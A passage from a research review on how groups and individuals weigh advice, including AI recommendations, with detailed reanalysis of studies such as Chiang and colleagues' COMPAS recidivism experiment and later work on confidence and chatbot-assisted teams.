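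Over all fifteen questions, the mean weight of advice was 0.36 for individuals and 0.23 for pairs. Pairs took less advice both on the original questions, where they were more confident but no more accurate than individuals, and on the new questions, where they were also more accurate. The researchers had expected pairs to gain no accuracy on questions where everyone errs in the same direction, but pairs did better there too.

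The second and third studies, with 250 students each, added pairs whose members wrote down private estimates before they talked. In both, the researchers gave every condition the same advice, taken from people who had worked alone in the first study. The errors below are for the nine original questions.

| | Alone | Pairs who talked at once | Pairs who first wrote private estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
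| Study 2: weight of advice | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Study 2: confidence | 2.50 | 2.77 | 2.80 |
| Study 2: error of first estimate | 17.08 | 15.18 | 15.34 |
| Study 3: weight of advice | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Study 3: confidence | 2.45 | 2.74 | 2.75 |
| Study 3: error of first estimate | 15.82 | 14.28 | 13.05 |

Across all three studies combined, the average error on these questions was 16.15 points for individuals, 15.28 for pairs who talked right away and 14.19 for pairs who wrote private estimates first. So each side of the 2013 dispute was partly right. Pairs who talk right away know a little more than one person and should take somewhat less advice, but they know less than pairs who think separately first.

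Private estimates made the pairs' joint answers more accurate but did not seem to make people any better at judging how good those answers were. Pairs with and without private estimates were about equally confident and gave advice about the same weight. Similarly, Allwood's 60 pairs were no better calibrated when they had answered alone first. Study 3 also included nine questions on which a few people give wildly wrong answers, such as the diameter of the Earth. On those questions, pairs were no more accurate than individuals but still took less advice.

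### How much of the effect is confidence

Minson and Mueller argued that pairs reject advice because collaboration makes them more confident. If so, pairs and individuals who are equally confident should take about the same amount of advice.

The 2019 data give only weak support to the idea that pairs resist advice because of inflated confidence. In Study 1, pairs' weight of advice was 0.13 lower than individuals', and confidence accounted for about 0.02 of the gap. It accounted for almost none of the gap in Study 2 and about 0.01 in Study 3, where the effect was not statistically significant. Across the three studies combined, the effect of confidence was detectable but made up about a tenth of the gap. The true share may be larger, because five-point ratings are a crude measure of how sure people are, but these results make it hard to argue that inflated confidence is the main reason pairs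 resist advice.

Schultze and colleagues' alternative is a rule of thumb, in which people give an adviser less weight simply because there are more of them. They turned it into a formula for a group of *N* people receiving advice from one person:

expected weight of advice = 1/(*N* + 1) × (individual's weight of advice / 0.5).

The first part is the correct weight if every opinion counts equally. The second reduces that weight in the same proportion that people working alone underweight advice. In Study 1, individuals gave advice a weight of 0.36, so the formula predicts 0.24 for pairs, who gave it 0.23. Across all three studies, the average prediction was off by less than 0.001. The formula gives 0.18 for three people and 0.12 for five, but the studies tested only pairs. Unlike a pair, a group of three can split two against one, and the result might change if the lone dissenter agrees with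 the adviser.

### What this predicts for a group with an AI

A group that forms its own view before seeing an AI recommendation should give the recommendation less weight than its members would alone. Suppose the three managers agree on 12 late deliveries before opening the AI's forecast of 18. With the weights above, each manager working alone would have moved to about 14.2, but together they should move to about 13.1. The smaller move leaves them closer to the truth if the true number is 10, but further from it if the true number is 18. Such groups should therefore over-rely on AI less than individuals do, and under-rely on it more.

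Whether a pair should give advice this little weight depends on how good the AI is. The correct weight of one third for a pair assumes that the adviser is no better than either member. If instead the AI's squared error is a quarter of one person's, and all the errors are independent, the best weight is 0.8 for someone working alone and 0.67 for a pair whose members thought separately. A pair that gives the AI 0.23, as if it were another student, ends with a squared error 0.31 times one person's, when it could have had 0.17. Groups that know the AI has a good record would presumably give it more weight, since individuals give more to advisers who seem good. No study here shows whether a pair would still give only two thirds of what an individual gives.

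The advice in the three 2019 studies came from strangers who gave a number and no reasons. Schultze and colleagues suggest that pairs might judge advice better if they could question the adviser, because two people can think of more revealing questions than one. A team can question a chatbot, though even its wrong answers may persuade them.

### When the AI speaks first

The timing of the advice is a more serious limit. In all these studies, people answered before they saw any advice, but an AI recommendation is often on the screen when a case opens. A manager who reads the forecast of 18 before she has thought about the supplier has no first estimate, so her weight of advice can't be calculated.

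In a 2011 online discussion of *The cost of collaboration*, Minson wrote that advice given before the joint judgment would have a different effect from advice given after it, probably something like anchoring, the tendency of estimates to stay close to a number people have already seen. In the same discussion, the psychologist Hugo Mercier described how this might work in a conversation. If the members disagree and the advice falls on one member's side, that member will support it. If they agree but the advice is far from their view, they may move further toward it when they have to consider it before finding out that they agree.

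In *Advice taking by groups*, Larson, Tindale and Yoon (2020) gave individuals and two-person teams advice on 15 general knowledge questions, each with a percentage as its answer. They required half of the teams to agree on an answer before the advice arrived and prevented the other half from agreeing. They predicted that teams with an agreed answer would discount advice more than individuals do, and that teams without one would discount it less if their members had begun with rather different opinions. The results supported most of their hypotheses. Their explanation is that reaching agreement makes people want the question closed, so they resist anything that would reopen it.

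On that account, groups resist outsiders because they have already agreed, and a team that reads the AI's answer first has not yet agreed on anything. This fits the first direct comparison of groups and individuals with the same AI, in 2023, in which groups followed the AI more than individuals did. It also suggests that such a team may resist the next person who disagrees with the AI. If the managers have agreed on the forecast of 18 and a warehouse clerk then says that the supplier has fixed its problems, they may resist the clerk's advice because they have already made up their minds. No study described here tested this, but if so, a wrong AI recommendation would be harder to correct after a meeting than before it.

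## 2023: The first direct comparison of groups and individuals with the same AI

In a 2023 experiment, Chiang and colleagues compared groups with individuals who had the same AI. People in advice studies usually form a view before they see the advice, but here everyone saw the AI's recommendation at the start of each case. The groups followed it more often than the individuals did, both when it was right and when it was wrong. In the 2019 advice studies, by contrast, pairs had taken less advice than individuals.

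### The task

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. They read profiles of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and predicted whether each would reoffend within two years. Each profile listed eight facts, such as the defendant's age, race, earlier crimes and current charge. It appeared beside a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial program that several US states have used to assess defendants. COMPAS gives a risk score from 1 to 10, and the researchers showed scores of 5 or more as "will reoffend" and lower scores as "will not reoffend".

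In the first phase of the experiment, workers judged eight defendants without any AI, and 1,444 of them passed an attention check. A few days later, 326 of them took part in the second phase. They began with eight practice cases, in which they saw COMPAS's prediction, made their own and then learned what the defendant had done. COMPAS was right in five of the eight, and the average participant was right 63.1% of the time, so people had reason to think the program was about as good as they were.

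Participants then completed six more cases, with no feedback and a bonus of $0.40 for each correct answer. Ninety-three people worked alone. The other 233 worked in 92 groups (49 of three people and 43 of two) and discussed each case by text chat, using animal avatars. A group could move on only when all its members had chosen the same answer. Each member then separately rated their confidence in it.

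### More reliance on right and wrong recommendations

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 60% | 73% |
| Over-reliance | 53% | 68% |
| Under-reliance | 37% | 24% |
| Correct answers | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The three differences in reliance are statistically significant, but the difference in accuracy is not (*p* = 0.452).

The researchers drew the six cases from a pool of 30 defendants. COMPAS would be right in about 57 of a hundred such cases. At the rates in the table, an individual would follow it in 36 of those 57 cases and in 23 of the 43 it gets wrong, and so give 56 correct answers. A group would follow it in 43 of the 57 and 29 of the 43, and give 57 correct answers, the same number as copying COMPAS every time. By relying on COMPAS more than individuals do, groups would gain seven correct answers and lose six.

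Groups were no better than individuals at telling which recommendations to follow. Individuals followed correct recommendations 10 points more often than wrong ones, and groups 8 points more often. Group members also didn't understand the program any better. When the researchers asked how much each of the eight facts influenced COMPAS, the correlation between answers and the true influence was 0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for group members, which is barely better than guessing.

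Chiang and colleagues do see one sign that groups used the AI selectively. In this pool, COMPAS wrongly predicted reoffending for 44.4% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 11.1% of the White defendants who did not. Yet groups, who relied on COMPAS more, were about equally accurate for Black and White defendants (56.9% and 58.7%), while individuals were 14 points less accurate for Black defendants than for White ones. This is encouraging, but the accuracy gap was the only one of five fairness measures on which groups and individuals reliably differed, and the researchers did not correct for testing several measures.

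Predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been right in 60% of cases, more often than COMPAS, the individuals or the groups. The pool had fifteen defendants of each race. The false positive rates of 44.4% and 11.1% are four in nine and one in nine, so nine defendants of each race did not reoffend and six did. COMPAS was wrong about 13 of the 30 defendants. Five of those errors were false positives, so the other eight were reoffenders it had predicted would not reoffend. It correctly identified only four of the twelve reoffenders.

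### Confidence

On the five-point scale, groups were slightly more confident than individuals in both their correct and incorrect answers, but neither difference was statistically significant.

The researchers then split the answers by whether people had followed COMPAS. Groups and individuals differed significantly in one of the four comparisons. When people correctly rejected a wrong recommendation, group members' average confidence was 4.09 and individuals' was 3.81 (*p* = 0.047 after correction for the four tests). Individuals were much less confident whenever they went against the program, but group members showed no similar drop.

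One possible reason is that a person who follows COMPAS already has its agreement, so agreement from colleagues adds little. Someone who rejects it alone has no support, while a group member who rejects it has the support of at least one colleague. This explanation would fit the finding of Baron and colleagues that agreement makes people more confident, but the experiment did not test it.

Chiang and colleagues describe the difference as potentially desirable, because people should be confident when they are right. But discussion may not have caused it. Groups rejected only 32% of the wrong recommendations, compared with 47% for individuals. If groups rejected only the most obviously wrong ones, they would be more confident about these cases even if discussion had no effect on their confidence. This is consistent with the researchers' suspicion that groups overrule the AI when one member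 strongly disagrees with it, usually because the case seems easy to that member.

The result is also only just significant, and the test may overstate the evidence for it. Members of a group rate the same decision after the same conversation, so their ratings are likely to be similar. In a separate analysis of who deserved credit for correct answers, the researchers treated more than 1,100 ratings from 326 people as independent. If they did the same with the confidence ratings, the true *p*-value is probably above 0.05.

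Ratings on such a scale can't show whether anyone was overconfident, but a pilot study hints that people were. Its participants judged the same 30 defendants alone and without COMPAS. They were right 47.5% of the time, worse than chance, but rated their confidence at 3.61, between "neither confident nor unconfident" and "confident".

The AI may have added to that confidence in both conditions. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), people working alone on several kinds of prediction, including recidivism, rated their confidence before and after AI advice. Their confidence rose in most conditions, whether the advice came from one AI or a panel of AIs.

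### What the groups wrote

The first message in every chat came from a "risk analysis bot" that stated COMPAS's prediction. The researchers read the chat logs and identified several ways groups used the prediction.

Many groups began their discussion with the program's prediction. Some members opened by saying they agreed with it, and one said a defendant had a single earlier offence, which could go either way, then reported the prediction. Other groups debated whether the prediction made sense.

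Members also cited the prediction as support for their own opinion. One thought that a woman would not reoffend because she had stayed out of trouble for 42 years, and added that the machine agreed. Everyone in the chat had already seen the prediction, so anyone who took such a comment as further support would be counting the prediction twice, like Glaeser and Sunstein's credulous Bayesians.

Groups could also use the AI to settle a disagreement. One group was discussing a man who had stolen a car. The first member thought he might reoffend but wasn't sure, and the second said he would not. The third suggested following the AI's recommendation since they couldn't agree, and the first gave in.

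Groups did not always defer to the AI. In one chat, a member was inclined to accept its prediction that the defendant would reoffend, but changed their mind as soon as another member pointed out that this was only his second offence and that the first dated from his youth. Some participants remembered that the AI had made mistakes in the practice cases, and some groups never mentioned the AI at all.

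Chiang and colleagues suggest that groups rely more on the AI because its recommendation anchors the discussion, some members keep reminding the others of it, and it offers an easy way to settle disagreements. They acknowledge that individuals also saw the recommendation first. Anchoring can therefore explain the difference only if discussion strengthens the anchoring effect, and hearing other opinions might just as well weaken it.

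The chat logs show that each of these things happened, but the paper does not report how often. The missing counts matter most for tie-breaking, where the three quoted examples come from only two participants.

### How much majority rule explains

The groups might have followed the AI more often even if nobody changed anyone's mind. Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, found no general pattern in experiments on whether groups are more biased than individuals. They then used Davis's social decision schemes to show that the answer depends on factors such as group size and the strength of individual bias, but most of all on how the group reaches its judgment.

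Chiang and colleagues did not run this kind of analysis, but their averages allow a rough version. It assumes that:

- each group member starts with the same chance of siding with the AI as a person working alone, which is 60%;
- members' first opinions are independent of each other;
- a group of three goes with its majority;
- a pair that disagrees goes with the AI.

By the majority-rule formula, a group of three would follow the AI 64.8% of the time. A pair would follow it 84% of the time, because it would go against the AI only if both members disagreed with it, which happens in 16% of cases (0.4 × 0.4). The predicted average across the 49 groups of three and 43 pairs is 74%. The real groups followed the AI 73% of the time.

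The same calculation applies to wrong recommendations, starting from the 53% that individuals followed, and to correct ones, starting from 63%. The table compares it with two other rules. In the first, divided pairs side with the AI only half the time. In the second, any divided group of two or three sides with the AI three times in four, regardless of which side has the majority.

| How often people followed the AI | All recommendations | Wrong ones | Correct ones |
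|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals, observed | 60% | 53% | 63% |
| Groups, observed | 73% | 68% | 76% |
| Majority rule, tied pairs side with the AI | 74% | 65% | 77% |
| Majority rule, tied pairs split evenly | 63% | 54% | 66% |
| Any divided group sides with the AI 75% of the time | 74% | 68% | 76% |

Majority rule, with ties resolved in favor of the AI's recommendation, predicts every observed figure to within three points. This fit depends mostly on the tie rule. If tied pairs had followed the AI half the time, voting would have raised reliance by only three points and over-reliance by one. The effect on over-reliance would have been so small because individuals followed wrong recommendations barely more than half the time, and a majority vote hardly changes a probability that close to one half. Voting therefore explains the result only if divided pairs followed the AI nearly every time.

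The rule in the last row fits even better, though its 75% was chosen to match the data. Under majority rule, two members who doubt the AI always outvote a third who trusts it, whereas under the last row's rule the third gets their way 75% of the time, so the AI's presence would be overturning majorities. These very different processes produce about the same averages, so a good fit is weak evidence for any one rule.

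The experiment's data could distinguish between these explanations. If ties go to the AI, majority rule predicts that pairs follow its recommendation 84% of the time and groups of three only 65%, but the main results combine the two group sizes. If groups of three also followed it well over 65% of the time, something besides voting must have happened in their discussions.

The exploratory results give one reason to doubt the tie-breaking explanation. The researchers used the predictions people had made without AI in the first phase to measure how much a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each person. They called a group highly diverse if even its two most similar members leaned in broadly opposite directions. The 13 highly diverse groups followed the AI 60% of the time, and the other 79 groups followed it 75% of the time (*p* = 0.033). Most of the 13 were probably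 pairs, since a group of three qualifies only if every two of its members lean in broadly opposite directions. If divided pairs let the AI decide, these groups should have followed it more often than the others. But 13 groups is a small sample, this was one of many comparisons, and the researchers warn against over-interpreting it.

If groups form at random, the calculated average stays the same even when some people trust the AI more than others. Differences between cases do affect it, as they did when some of the AI's mistakes were more plausible to the managers than others. If each person follows the AI 40% of the time in half of the cases and 80% of the time in the other half, majority rule with ties going to the AI predicts that groups will follow it 71% of the time.

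The figures are also uncertain. With 93 individuals, the true rate behind the observed 60% could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 65%, which puts the prediction for groups between 68% and 79%. The match to within one point is therefore partly luck. Vote-counting with a tilt toward the AI can produce the groups' higher reliance without anyone persuading anyone, but the averages don't rule persuasion out.

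Davis's method, from *Group decision and social interaction*, needs the group members' own first preferences. The calculation has to use the preferences of people who worked alone instead, and this substitution is untested. Group members may have approached the cases differently because they knew they would have to agree with someone.

### How the groups formed

Assignment to conditions was not completely random. Participants assigned to groups of three did the cases alone if they waited more than five minutes for the others to arrive. This moved 22 people into the individual condition, almost a quarter of its 93 members. People who arrive when few others are online, or who finish the practice cases unusually quickly or slowly, may differ from other participants.

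They are unlikely to explain the main result. The 22 would have to have followed the AI only 18% of the time for the 71 people originally assigned to work alone to have relied on it as much as the groups did. On the practice cases, the researchers also found no significant difference between the two conditions in accuracy or reliance on the AI.

The pairs are a bigger complication. They began as groups of three, but one member left or the researchers removed them for doing nothing for two minutes. The 92 groups lost at least 43 of their original 276 members this way. The researchers removed inactive people only from groups, so inattentive people working alone could stay in the data. Even so, if 16% of the individuals had answered at random, the others would have followed the AI about 62% of the time, still far below the groups' 73%.

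The losses make the majority-rule calculation less reliable. A group that lost a member halfway through the six cases was a group of three for the first half, and ties are much less likely with three people. If all 43 pairs had started as groups of three, the prediction would drop from 74% to 69%.

### Polarization and confidence change went unmeasured

Nobody can calculate polarization, choice shift or any rise in confidence without private judgments on the six cases from before the chat. In the data, a group whose three members all agreed with the AI from the start looks the same as one in which a single member persuaded the other two to agree with it.

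Some of the measured reliance may also be coincidence, because people in the pilot who had never seen COMPAS's predictions agreed with them 42.3% of the time. The individuals' 60% rate suggests that the program influenced them, but it doesn't show in which cases. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) later had every member make a prediction before seeing the AI's, and settled the group's answer by majority vote.

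The experiment also had no groups without AI, which is just as serious a limitation. COMPAS predicted "will not reoffend" for 21 of the 30 defendants, so if groups were more lenient than individuals, they would appear to rely more on the AI. If discussion made people 15 points more likely to predict that a defendant would not reoffend, whatever COMPAS recommended, their agreement with it would rise by six points, nearly half of the 13-point difference between groups and individuals. There is no evidence that this happened, but the experiment cannot rule it out.

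The setting also limits the result. The participants were strangers who chatted by text, had no special knowledge of criminal justice and never worked together again. They found the task very hard, which may have made them rely more on the program. Their practice cases had also shown them that it was often wrong. A hospital team might rely more on a much better AI, though experienced clinicians might overrule it more often.

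Every member of a group also had the same eight facts and the same prediction, so there was no hidden profile to uncover. Members could contribute only different readings of the facts, such as differing views on whether an offence committed as a teenager should count for much. The experiment was not designed to measure how an AI recommendation affects a team whose members know different things.

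## 2023 to 2026: Later experiments on teams that use AI

Chiang and colleagues measured confidence only at the end of their 2023 experiment, so they could not show whether discussion had changed it. Answering that question also requires data on people who work alone, because if an AI makes them more confident before they speak to anyone, discussion can't explain all of a team's confidence.

### Confidence rises before anyone meets

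*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people, all working alone. Participants tried to solve seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, each with a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation either way.

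The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, with 121 people who had no chatbot and 238 who did.

| | Without the chatbot | With the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers when the chatbot was right | – | 71.0% |
| Correct answers when the chatbot was wrong | – | 31.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 45.8% | about 51% |
| Confidence, from 0 to 100 | 65.3 | 77.0 |

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people consulted a chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny.

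The chatbot was right about half the time. Access to it raised accuracy by about 5 points and confidence by nearly 12, so confidence became inflated even without any discussion. If the confidence slider is read as a percentage, people were overconfident by about 20 points without the chatbot and 26 with it. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not reliably less confident.

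The same rise in confidence could be reasonable with a more accurate chatbot. If people used the chatbot the same way however accurate it was, one that was right on two thirds of the puzzles would have raised their accuracy by about 12 points, matching the rise in confidence. One that was right more often would have left people less overconfident than they were without it.

The third experiment, with 450 people, suggests a smaller effect. Participants rated their confidence after each answer instead of once at the end. Their confidence averaged 77.5 on the one puzzle they had to solve without the chatbot and 82.2 on the others, while accuracy rose from about 53% to 56%. Confidence rose only a point or so more than accuracy. But people were about equally confident whether the chatbot was right or wrong, although they did far better when it was right. When people were paid for correct answers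 and told after each puzzle whether they were right, they rejected 42% of the wrong advice, compared with 20% otherwise.

Wharton Executive Education (2026) presents these findings as significant for managers, but applying them to a team takes further assumptions. Suppose three people from the first experiment solve a puzzle separately, with the same chatbot answer available, and then find that they agree. Suppose also that their errors have no common source except the chatbot, and that everyone who is wrong gives the same tempting answer. Their shared answer would be right 53% of the time, compared with 51% for one person. If each of them is 77% sure and they treat the three answers as independent evidence, they will be 97% sure.

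This applies to people who compare answers without explaining them to each other.

### Confidence moves toward the AI's own

Many AI systems also state how sure they are. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people's own confidence moves toward the AI's. The 270 participants read eight facts about a person, such as age and occupation, and predicted whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. They judged 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone. The AI was right on 32 of its 40 cases (80%) and stated an average confidence of 80.4%, so it was close to calibrated. Participants' own answers were right 63.9% of the time.

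Participants' average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and stayed closer afterwards, though the effect weakened. Their accuracy did not detectably change. It made no detectable difference whether the AI gave advice, had an equal say or made the decisions while people watched. The effect was smaller when participants were told after each case whether they had been right, and it was then no longer detectable once the AI had gone.

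Li and colleagues measured the distance between a person's confidence and the AI's, so someone who dropped from 90% to 80% also counts as having moved closer. Alignment therefore doesn't always mean higher confidence. But 80% fit the AI's accuracy and was too high for the participants'. Someone who is right 64% of the time and comes to report 80% confidence is 16 points overconfident. The experiment also had no group that judged all 120 cases without an AI, so practice may explain some of the movement, although the distance dropped when the AI appeared.

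In every case, participants gave their own answer and confidence before they saw the AI's, so the AI's statements on earlier cases must have moved their confidence. Even in a team that collects private judgments before opening the AI's recommendation, members who have used the system for months may have adopted its usual level of confidence. If three managers each say 80% for that reason, they will appear to have separate grounds for their confidence.

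### Student teams that relied on the AI less

In Natali, Marconi and colleagues' *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, the AI misled groups less often than individuals, whereas groups in a 2023 study had followed wrong recommendations more often than individuals did. The participants were 46 master's students who solved 19 logic puzzles with four answer options each. Twenty-two worked alone with the AI, and the other 24 worked with it in teams of four. The AI was a mock-up of a chatbot with prepared answers. The researchers made the first nine answers right to build trust, and six of the last ten wrong.

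All students first answered privately and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. Some teams then discussed the puzzle and agreed on an answer before they saw the AI's. They could revise their own answer afterwards. Other teams saw the AI's answer before they talked. The table shows how often each kind of team was wrong. The first column combines the members' private answers, weighted by their confidence.

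| | Private answers combined | After discussion without AI | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that talked first | 50% | 42% | 25% |
| Teams that saw the AI first | 42% | – | 21% |

Students who worked alone with the AI were wrong 31% of the time, about as often as the AI itself (32%), while the teams did better than the AI. In the teams that talked first, discussion removed 6 of 38 errors and the AI's advice removed another 13.

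These figures come from very few teams. The paper reports six, but its statistics cover 57 and 76 team decisions on 19 puzzles, which would mean three teams of one kind and four of the other. One good puzzle-solver could raise a team's accuracy across all 19 puzzles, yet the tests treat each decision as separate evidence. Even so, neither kind of team was significantly more accurate than the AI.

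Natali and colleagues also measured over-reliance differently from Chiang and colleagues. They used the stricter definition, which counts over-reliance only when the starting answer was right. A team's starting answer was either the one it had agreed on or the weighted combination of its members' private answers. When a team starts out right, several members are usually right, so a wrong recommendation has to change more people's minds than it would with one student who may have guessed. Part of the teams' advantage may therefore come from how over-reliance was measured.

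Teams that talked first were misled by the AI less often than teams that saw its answer first, but they more often kept a wrong answer when the AI was right. That fits earlier research on advice, in which groups that had already agreed on an answer gave less weight to outside advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that talking first also made teams less willing to change their minds, but those teams had only one minute to consider the AI's answer, while the others had two.

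### When the AI contradicts the group

A shared AI recommendation can also push a group away from its initial view. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, using a hidden profile like the one Stasser and Titus devised.

Their 81 student teams chose one of four candidates for a job as an airline pilot. The best had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. The researchers divided the facts so that most members would prefer one of the wrong candidates. Members spent ten minutes memorizing their share, named a favourite privately and then talked for up to half an hour. The teams worked under three conditions:

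- Three people without an AI.
- Three people with a chatbot that had all the facts and recommended the best candidate.
- Two people with a chatbot that had only the third person's share of the facts and recommended a wrong candidate.

The researchers built the chatbot on GPT-3.5, which is now an old model, and gave it the candidate facts directly. The teams did not know how much information it had.

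| | No AI | Fully informed AI | Partly informed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that chose the best candidate | 28% | 68% | 29% |
| Teams that accepted the AI's recommendation | – | 79% | 41% |
| Facts known to everyone that teams mentioned | 58% | 82% | 86% |
| Facts known to one member that teams mentioned | 39% | 79% | 58% |

Without an AI, 92% of teams chose a candidate whom at least one member had preferred from the start. With the fully informed AI, teams most often chose a candidate who had had very little support beforehand. The AI had no information beyond what the team collectively held, but each member had seen only part of it. The persuasive-arguments account predicts that a recommendation backed by facts new to most members will change minds, and here it moved members away from their initial preferences.

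The partly informed AI also provided new facts, which teams discussed at length. But they trusted this AI less (3.21 out of 5, against 3.47), questioned it more and mostly chose their own favourites. All eight teams that found the best candidate included someone who had preferred that candidate beforehand. Zercher and colleagues think members distrusted facts that nobody on the team could confirm.

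Teams accepted 79% of the right recommendations and 41% of the wrong ones. This 38-point gap is much larger than the 8-point gap in 2023, but no team received both kinds of recommendation from the same AI, so none had to tell them apart. Some of the teams that chose the wrong candidate their AI recommended may have done so by coincidence. Teams without an AI chose a wrong candidate 72% of the time. If the three wrong candidates were equally popular, a team that ignored the AI would still match a wrong recommendation about 24% of the time.

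*Competent but Rigid* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested group decisions in which an AI's vote counted as much as a person's. Two English teachers and a simulated AI member ranked three student essays. A machine-learning model supplied the AI's scores and reasons, while a hidden researcher controlled when it spoke. Each member first ranked the essays alone. The members then presented their rankings, discussed them for up to 15 minutes and voted separately.

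Under this rule, two teachers who agree outvote the AI, but when they disagree, its vote can decide the outcome. The teachers also hear the AI's ranking and reasons before they vote, so if it persuades one of them, its view has two of the three votes.

The 20 teachers, in ten groups, thought the AI could make the result more objective and fair, but they gave it a secondary role because it could not take in their opinions or follow the discussion. In pilot tests, participants had said the AI stated its conclusions aggressively and sounded like a "reference answer", so the researchers made it speak more tentatively when the model's confidence was low.

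Zheng and colleagues also cite an early experiment by Foster and Coovert, in which true and false recommendations from a simulated agent both significantly influenced groups of students. The teachers may have been harder to sway because grading essays is their job.

### AI users who expected less of their work

The largest of these team experiments found lower confidence among people who used AI. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) studied 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The professionals developed ideas for products, packaging or marketing in their own line of business during one-day online workshops. Some worked alone and others in pairs of one commercial and one research specialist. Some individuals and some pairs used a chatbot built on GPT-4.

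Experts scored the proposals without knowing how anyone had worked. Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. Adding a colleague barely raised the average quality of work done with AI, but it may have mattered more for the best work. Pairs with AI had about a 15% chance of producing a proposal in the top tenth, compared with 5.8% for people working alone without AI.

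Right after submitting a proposal, participants said whether they expected it to be in the top 10%. AI users were 9.2 percentage points less likely to say yes than people who had worked alone without AI, even though the AI users' proposals were better on average.

This result may not contradict Shaw and Nave's, because the two studies measured different things. Shaw and Nave's participants rated their confidence in their own answers, while the professionals guessed how they ranked against other people. Someone who believes that AI improves everybody's proposals may expect a lower rank without thinking any less of their own proposal. The company also chose the best proposals separately within each condition, so AI users were competing with other AI users. The researchers asked only once, after the work was done, so the answers can't show whether talking to a partner changed anyone's confidence.

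Without AI, pairs' proposals tended to be either technical or commercial, probably depending on which member had more influence. With AI, most fell between the two. Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured this with a coefficient that is higher when scores form two clusters, and it was 0.564 for pairs without AI and 0.482 for pairs with it. An even spread would give about 0.556, so the clusters were faint even without AI. The experts rated finished proposals, not the members' opinions, so the change is not evidence that any group polarized less. It does suggest that working with the same AI can draw people with different backgrounds toward the middle.

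The four group experiments recorded quite different things before and after people worked together.

| Experiment | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Natali and colleagues | Each member's answer and confidence | The team's answer |
| Zercher and colleagues | Each member's favourite candidate | The team's choice and members' trust in the AI |
| Zheng and colleagues | Each member's ranking | Each member's ranking |
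| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | Members' emotions | Members' emotions and whether they expected a top-10% result |

None of these experiments measured confidence both before and after the discussion. Natali and colleagues came closest, because they recorded each student's confidence in a private answer to each puzzle before the discussion. Collecting another private answer and rating afterward would have shown whether the teams became more confident and whether any increase was justified. Zheng and colleagues' rankings could show teachers moving toward the AI or toward each other, but every group had an AI member, so the AI's influence can't be separated from the human colleague's.

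### Why the results conflict

The 2023 experiment and Natali and colleagues' experiment differ in several ways at once, and neither varied them one at a time.

The difference I'd expect to matter most is whether members can prove an answer to each other.

How a team decides on an answer could matter a lot when the AI is wrong. In Shaw and Nave's data, a person working alone was right 31.5% of the time when the chatbot was wrong. Suppose three such people form a team and make their errors independently. The team will be right 68% of the time if one member who sees the right answer can always convince the others, but only 24% of the time if the majority wins.

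In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never, and their accuracy did not reliably depend on whether its answers were right. A randomly formed team of three would include at least one such person 73% of the time. On logic puzzles, that person can explain the solution to the others, as the best members did in Trouche and colleagues' groups, but when a team predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, nobody can prove the answer during the discussion.

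But people don't always follow an AI when they can't check it. Zercher and colleagues' teams mostly rejected the partly informed AI, apparently because of its unconfirmed facts. The team members already had their own favourites, based on facts they had memorized. Members of the 2023 groups could all see the same eight facts and hadn't committed to a choice beforehand, so they had less basis for disagreeing with the AI.

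The experiments also differ in whether members committed to an answer before they heard from the AI. Natali, Zercher, Zheng and their colleagues all had members form a private view first, and Chiang and colleagues did not. A member who has already chosen an answer has a position to defend, and the AI can't anchor a judgment made before its answer was seen. This would explain why the later teams deferred less, but none of these experiments varied only whether members judged first.

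Group size is a weaker explanation. The majority-rule calculation for 2023 counted ties as following the AI, so pairs followed it more often than groups of three did. Groups of four can also tie, and by the same calculation they would follow the AI 82% of the time, so Natali and colleagues' teams of four should have relied on it heavily. But if ties go either way equally often, groups of four follow the AI 65% of the time, the same as groups of three, so how a group breaks ties matters more here than its size.

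The AI's accuracy affects whether extra reliance does harm. Suppose groups follow an AI's yes-or-no recommendations 14 percentage points more often than individuals do, whether the AI is right or wrong, roughly as happened in 2023. Their accuracy advantage over individuals is then 14 points times the share of recommendations that are right minus the share that are wrong. Groups gain about 2 points if the AI is right 57% of the time, more than 8 at 80%, and nearly 13 at 95%.

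Experimenters often choose a weak AI so that they can observe enough mistakes. COMPAS was right on 57% of the defendants, Natali and colleagues' mock-up on 68% of the puzzles and Shaw and Nave's chatbot on about half. This low accuracy makes over-reliance look more harmful overall than it would be with a better system. People may also behave differently with an AI that is rarely wrong. Natali and colleagues' students saw six wrong answers in the last ten puzzles, which gave them far more reason to start checking than a team has when its AI is wrong once in twenty cases.

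## 2024 to 2026: Adding dissent to the discussion

A team whose AI is rarely wrong has few chances to learn to doubt it. One remedy is to have a team member or a chatbot argue against the view the group is forming. Since 2024, researchers have tried using large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in this role.

### What an objection is worth

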